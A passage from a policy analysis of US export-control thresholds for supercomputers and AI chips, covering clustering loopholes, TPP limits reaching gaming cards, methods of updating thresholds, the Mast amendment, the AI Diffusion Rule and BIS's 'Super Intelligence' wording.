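GAO's 2000 report also concluded that the whole system was ineffective because the government judged computers one at a time, while a buyer could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. Clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for China. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

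Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that a cluster is harder to run than to build because, without a supplier's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and manage the flow of data themselves. An advisory committee had examined three alternatives to MTOPS, but GAO found that none would solve the clustering problem.

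The 2006 formula did not solve this problem either. In BIS's guide, a Cray supercomputer with 4,096 Opteron cores, joined by Cray's own network, scores 6.39 weighted teraflops, more than eight times the limit at the time. Four-core servers with the same total number of Opteron cores, running at the same speed but connected by Ethernet, would score 0.00624, because the formula counts only the fastest server. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a January 2006 report for Congress, still counted clusters of workstations as high performance computers.

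BIS made this choice knowingly, setting the limit at 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary processors were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. Requiring a license for the Cray made some sense because few companies could build one, while nearly anyone could buy the servers for a cluster.

GAO's criticism applies less strongly to AI accelerators. Clusters in 2000 were built from mass-market parts, but the best parts for an AI cluster are controlled and come from a handful of companies. The closest modern parallel to those earlier clusters is a data center full of gaming cards. Section 744.24 counts clusters by adding up the TPP a data center supplies to Chinese companies, but it covers only clusters made of controlled chips.

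### When 4,800 TPP would reach an ordinary gaming card

A limit that never changes will eventually cover products that nobody meant to restrict. For example, GAO reported that by August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor had a speed of 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, at least twice the 1,500 MTOPS that had defined a supercomputer in 1994.

The most expensive gaming cards already exceed 4,800 TPP. We can estimate when an ordinary card, meaning a new one costing about $500 to $550, will do the same if we assume that the formula stays the same and that TPP at this price keeps growing at its recent rate. Nvidia's RTX 3070, launched in October 2020 at $499, has a TPP of about 1,301. The RTX 5070, launched in March 2025 at $549, has about 1,976, an increase of about 10 percent a year.

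An ordinary card would have to become 2.43 times as fast (4,800 ÷ 1,976) to reach the limit. If speed grows 10 percent a year, that would take a little over nine years, until 2034.

The estimate depends heavily on the growth rate, which comes from only two products. If these cards improved as quickly as Nvidia's data center chips, whose 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years, the first would reach 4,800 in early 2027. The slower rate is more plausible because it comes from cards of this kind. Nvidia could also delay the date by limiting how fast the cards do AI arithmetic, as it did with the RTX 5090 D. BIS therefore probably has several years before it must choose between raising the limit for consumer chips and requiring licenses for ordinary cards, but it should check the figures with each new generation of cards.

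### Ways to change a threshold

The government can update a definition in several ways, and the fastest ones usually give exporters the least warning.

| Method | Speed | Notice to exporters | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | In force as soon as BIS publishes it | Often only days | Other departments and the White House, before publication |
| Letter to one company | Days | None for companies that get no letter | Hardly anyone outside the executive branch |
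| Fixed review date | Usually every six or 12 months | The date is known, but not the result | Whoever must approve the resulting rule |
| Limit tied to the best product on sale | Automatic, if the rule contains a formula | Depends on when manufacturers announce products | Nobody, once the formula is in force |
| Number in a statute | Often more than a year | Long, because bills are public | Either house of Congress or the President |

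The November 2026 rule is an example of the first method. BIS made it available for public inspection on November 16 and put it into force on November 19. Morrison Foerster notes that goods already on their way could qualify for a 30-day grace period. The 1994 computer rule also took effect on the day it was published, with no formal comment period, because the usual requirements do not apply to foreign affairs. Acting quickly prevents companies from stockpiling, but it also means that errors reach the regulations before outsiders can point them out.

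A letter, like those BIS sent about the H20, works best as a temporary measure while BIS writes a public rule.

Fixed review dates force officials to revisit control thresholds. In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review computer controls every six months, and a rule in the Federal Register (2000) repeated the commitment. Threshold increases followed in early 2000, August 2000 and January 2001. But a regular schedule does not guarantee careful analysis. GAO found that the August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticized the justifications for later changes.

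Those reviews effectively tied the limit to products that manufacturers expected to sell. Officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because the industry forecast that eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available within months. According to IT World Canada, they based the later limit of 190,000 MTOPS mainly on computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. This approach let ordinary business computers be exported without licenses, but the forecasts came from manufacturers, who had an interest in higher limits. GAO testified in 2000 that nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms officials used to justify the 1999 increase.

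A precise formula would avoid that argument, but it could let one company's new product change the legal status of older chips, including those of other companies. Suppose BIS set the limit at 10 percent of the TPP of the fastest accelerator on sale. The limit would have been 1,582 when the H100 was the fastest and would now be 6,000, which would free the A100. Part of that nearly fourfold increase would be misleading, because Blackwell Ultra has only 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed.

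Congress can also slow changes without setting the limits itself. After learning that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American supercomputers, it passed a law in 1997 that made the President report to Congress and wait before raising certain limits. The wait was at first 180 days and later 60. Notices published with a White House (2006) letter on computer controls show that a notification limit of 28,000 MTOPS, announced in August 2000, did not take effect until February 26, 2001. The next increase, to 85,000, replaced it 22 days later, on March 20.

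International agreement adds more delay. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the limit to 70 weighted teraflops, but the government did not report the change to Congress until February 2011. The increase took effect 15 months after the agreement.

A control limit is easier to update when it appears in only one place. In 2006 BIS found that officials had repeatedly raised the main limit but overlooked a limit of 500 MTOPS in a section on processing times. BIS also converted the lowest limit in 4A994, 6 MTOPS, into 0.00001 weighted teraflops. That is roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985, so by 2006 almost every working computer exceeded it.

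### The Mast amendment

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would put the chip thresholds in a statute. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered it in June 2026 as a change to a larger bill. It would require a license to send a "covered integrated circuit" to companies in China and a few other countries, or to companies with a parent there. BIS would have to deny every application for a faster group of "restricted" chips.

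The definition of a covered chip has three overlapping parts: products in 3A090, 4A090 and "related" ECCNs, products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those, and chips that meet numerical thresholds. The thresholds include the familiar tests of TPP and performance density, as well as the memory and interconnect limits that BIS reportedly used in the H20 letters. Every exporter could then read those limits in a public law.

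Because the law refers to ECCNs, it would presumably cover any chips BIS added to 3A090 at once. A chip that BIS removed could remain covered, since the law also has its own numerical thresholds. A court might also decide that the reference means the list as it stood when Congress passed the law. Mast could have settled this by adding a date or the words "as amended".

"Functionally equivalent" is the weakest part of the amendment. The amendment provides no measure of equivalence, so the maker of a chip just below every numerical threshold could not be sure that the law didn't cover it. The phrase would discourage manufacturers from designing products just under a threshold, but it would also remove much of the certainty that numerical thresholds are supposed to provide.

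A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The second test would stop Nvidia from selling half a B200, which would have a TPP of 18,000 but a performance density of about 22.5. A chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, would also be restricted if it met the ordinary 3A090 thresholds.

| Product | Covered | Restricted |
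|---|---|---|
| H200 | Yes | No |
| B200 | Yes | Yes |
| New chip with the H200's specifications | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | Yes, because of its memory bandwidth | No |
| New chip with the H20's arithmetic speed and faster memory | Yes | No |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | No | No |
| Switch chip for data centers | Possibly | No |

The date is a clever way to prevent a new series of chips made for China. BIS could approve an H200, but it would have to refuse an identical chip launched in 2027. But "first marketed" needs a definition, because companies often sell an old processor with new memory. The test for new chips also leaves out memory bandwidth, so BIS could still license an H20 successor with much faster memory.

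The exclusions have some surprising results. An RTX 5090 is in 3A090.a, but the amendment excludes any chip that its maker does not design or market for data centers. The existing regulation would still apply to the card. A switch chip with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second does no AI arithmetic, but it moves 6,400 gigabytes per second, almost six times the interconnect limit. The amendment could cover it if it counts as having a "digital processing unit", a term the amendment does not define.

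The amendment also freezes the formulas for TPP and performance density as they stood on January 1, 2026. If BIS later improved its formula, exporters might have to calculate two versions of TPP. A similar problem arose with the 1997 law, which refers to composite theoretical performance. BIS was still citing that wording in 2023, 17 years after it had abandoned the measure. The amendment does not define total DRAM bandwidth, and BIS's definition dates from January 15, 2026, two weeks after the freeze date.

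BIS could not change the thresholds until 24 months after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The text sets no deadline for the strategy, but the department would have to deny all licenses for covered chips until 14 days after submitting it, which would give it a strong reason to finish. At the recent rate of improvement, Nvidia's data center chips would become about 2.6 times as fast in 24 months.

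Even then, BIS would need to consult congressional committees, update the strategy and win a majority vote in the Operating Committee for Export Policy. The committee's voting members represent the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, so any two could block a change. These conditions would prevent an administration from quietly relaxing the definition to permit a sale, but they also apply to tightening it. A manufacturer that found a gap could use it for at least two years unless BIS closed it through 3A090.

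The amendment had not become law by late October 2026. It would have canceled existing licenses as soon as it passed, but Nvidia was still selling licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Similar proposals have also had trouble. Mast's committee approved an earlier bill on chip sales in January 2026. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. Getting a strict definition through both houses is much harder than winning the committee support it may have.

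### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule failed in a different way, in that its text stopped matching what the government did. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, BIS tightened its chip controls, added license exceptions and created a control on the weights of some advanced AI models. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that the new worldwide license requirement covered 3A090.a chips, 4A090.a computers and the related .z items.

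BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Under that text, an American company that wanted to send 300 H200 servers to a Polish buyer in June 2026 needed a license, because the exceptions were mainly for smaller orders and for exports to 18 close allies, such as Germany. The company could spend time applying for a license it did not need in practice, or ship without one and trust BIS not to enforce the rule.

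More seriously, the rule had also restated some older requirements that BIS still meant to enforce, so exporters could not tell from the announcement which provisions no longer applied.

BIS could have avoided this with a short rule that suspended the worldwide requirement and left everything else in place. It could easily have done so in January 2026, when it amended the same part of the regulations to change its review policy for China. China was clearer in one respect when it suspended its own rare earth controls, because it gave exact start and end dates.

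The November 2026 rule removed most of the framework, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a license exception for companies that make advanced chips and restored earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The exporter can now ship its servers to the Polish buyer without a license, both under the text of the regulations and in practice, provided the buyer has no Chinese parent and no other restriction applies.

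### From "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

Official vocabulary can change too. BIS's November rule replaces "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and a footnote cites Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, as the reason.

The new term is confusing because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. A new reader might think "advanced SI semiconductors" are a special group of chips for such systems, when BIS means the same accelerators as before. In its 2023 rule, BIS had also already used "SI" in the EAR to mean "Significant Items", a category that includes technology for the hottest parts of jet engines.

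The performance tests in 3A090 use neither term, so the change does not affect which chips they cover. A definition like the one in S. 321, which depends on whether hardware serves "artificial intelligence", would be more exposed to such changes. Drafters can avoid the problem by leaving both terms out of the definition and using them only to explain its purpose.
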